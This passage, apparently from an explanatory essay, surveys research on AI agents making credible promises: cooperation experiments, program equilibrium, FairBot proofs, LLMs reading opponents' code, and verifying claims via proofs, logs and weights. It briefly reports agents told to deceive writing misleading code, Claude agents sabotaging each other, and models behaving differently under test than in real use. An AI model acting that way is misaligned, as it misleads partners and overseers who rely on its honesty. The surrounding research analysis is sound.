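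The parties also have to know what would count as keeping the promise. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, pays bonuses that its managers and workers consider fair, but no manual can define a fair bonus for every worker in every year. Toyota asks assembly workers to solve problems that nobody can list in advance. Gibbons and Henderson note that rival carmakers struggled for years to copy Toyota's methods, even though there are more than 300 books about the company. A lack of published information can't explain their difficulty. When a promise can't be fully spelled out and a partner does something unexpected, it's hard to tell cheating from a misunderstanding.

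Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to support cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the table, 0% means every player defected in their four games, and 100% means every player cooperated.

| Support | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's recent games | 32% |
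| Changing partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 23% |
| A mediator that acts for agents who hand it their decision | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

In theory, each of these supports can sustain full cooperation. The more detailed record didn't help, though the difference between the two kinds of record could be due to chance. Contracts and mediators did best, but the experiment's software carried them out automatically and could see what every agent had done. Outside the experiment, someone would have to check whether each agent had done its part before releasing a payment.

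### Programs that read each other

Software may have a way to make promises credible that people lack, which is to show others the code that will make its decision. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Both owners submit a program that can read the other's code, and each chooses this one:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

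The two programs match, so each owner gets 2. If one owner switches to any other program, the programs no longer match, so the partner's program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing programs, even though the game is played only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs is enough to make them defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead run its partner's code to see what it would do. But if the partner does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

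Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program that avoids both problems. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates".

1. If there is a proof of A, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
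2. If there is a proof of B, FairBot 1 finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
5. So there is a proof of "A and B". Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, even though it initially looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. If its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages.

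FairBot's code would fit in a short message, but searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computing. A simple version tries every possible proof up to a certain length, and each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. At a billion candidates a second, trying every string of 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years. Much quicker methods exist for programs like FairBot, whose behavior follows from a formula in a simple logic. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) calls formal proof "hopeless in practice" for ordinary programs written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

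Language models can judge a program by reading its code, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Even with the original names, it misjudged about one program in eight, and none of the programs was written to fool it.

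The researchers then had Kimi K2 agents write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs mostly analysed the opponent's code in the first round and relied on the opponent's past behavior afterwards. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its reader.

Glass replaced code with plain language. Each of nine players had a written strategy, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided whether the first would share a sum of money or keep it all. Sharing only with players who would share in return came first, and always keeping everything came last. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with Opus on at least 78 of the 81 decisions. But Opus carried out every strategy as written, so no player could publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one. Real agents would first have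 to show that they follow the strategies they publish.

### Sending the evidence too

The best argument that bandwidth matters for trust is that it could make claims easier to check by letting agents send the evidence with them. People usually check a colleague's work from a summary, but an agent could send its full log, its code or a formal proof.

Longer messages can save the receiver work. Someone who is told only that 8,633 isn't prime has to look for its factors, but someone who is told that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can check the claim with one multiplication. Formal proofs have the same advantage, because a computer can check each step even if finding the proof took years.

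Very large proofs can take a long time to send, but checking them may take even longer. In 2016, three mathematicians produced a proof about Pythagorean triples that filled about 200 terabytes, which would take over 18 days to send at a gigabit a second. They compressed it to 68 gigabytes, which takes nine minutes to send, but rebuilding and checking the proof takes around 30,000 hours of processor time, or 30 hours on a thousand processors. A proof also covers only what has been stated precisely, so it could show that a program never pays out more than its budget, but not that a bonus is fair.

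Logs, like the traces described earlier, arrive far faster than an agent can read them, though it could search for the important parts or read a random sample. But if the sender wrote the log, it is another claim that may be incomplete or false. The receiver needs a record from a system that the sender can't edit, and a wider channel doesn't provide one.

Code is even less informative about language-model agents. FairBot's code contains its whole decision rule, whereas an agent's code mostly passes text to a model, whose weights largely determine the output. Sending a trillion weights takes hours over a gigabit link, so bandwidth would matter if agents exchanged them. But nobody can yet reliably read an agent's intentions from its weights, a problem that sceptics also raise about Dai's merging proposal.

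Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using models' internal states. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 13% when measured by their written answers and 9% when measured by the classifiers. The researchers also built a detector for the remaining shared mistakes, which scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers learned from factual claims with known answers, and it is much harder to collect examples of models that intend to break a promise.

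An agent with its partner's weights could also run copies of the partner in staged situations, as Shulman suggests for emulations, but ruling out rare betrayals takes a lot of testing. If a copy keeps its promise in all of n independent tests, the agent can be 95% confident that it breaks such promises less than about 3/n of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the copy would have to behave the same way in tests as it would when the stakes are real.

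Even a perfect reading of an agent's weights would not be enough to predict its behavior, which also depends on its instructions. The Claude agents that sabotaged each other over the backend had identical weights but different instructions. A partner would also need to know the agent's current instructions, which its user can change right after the check.
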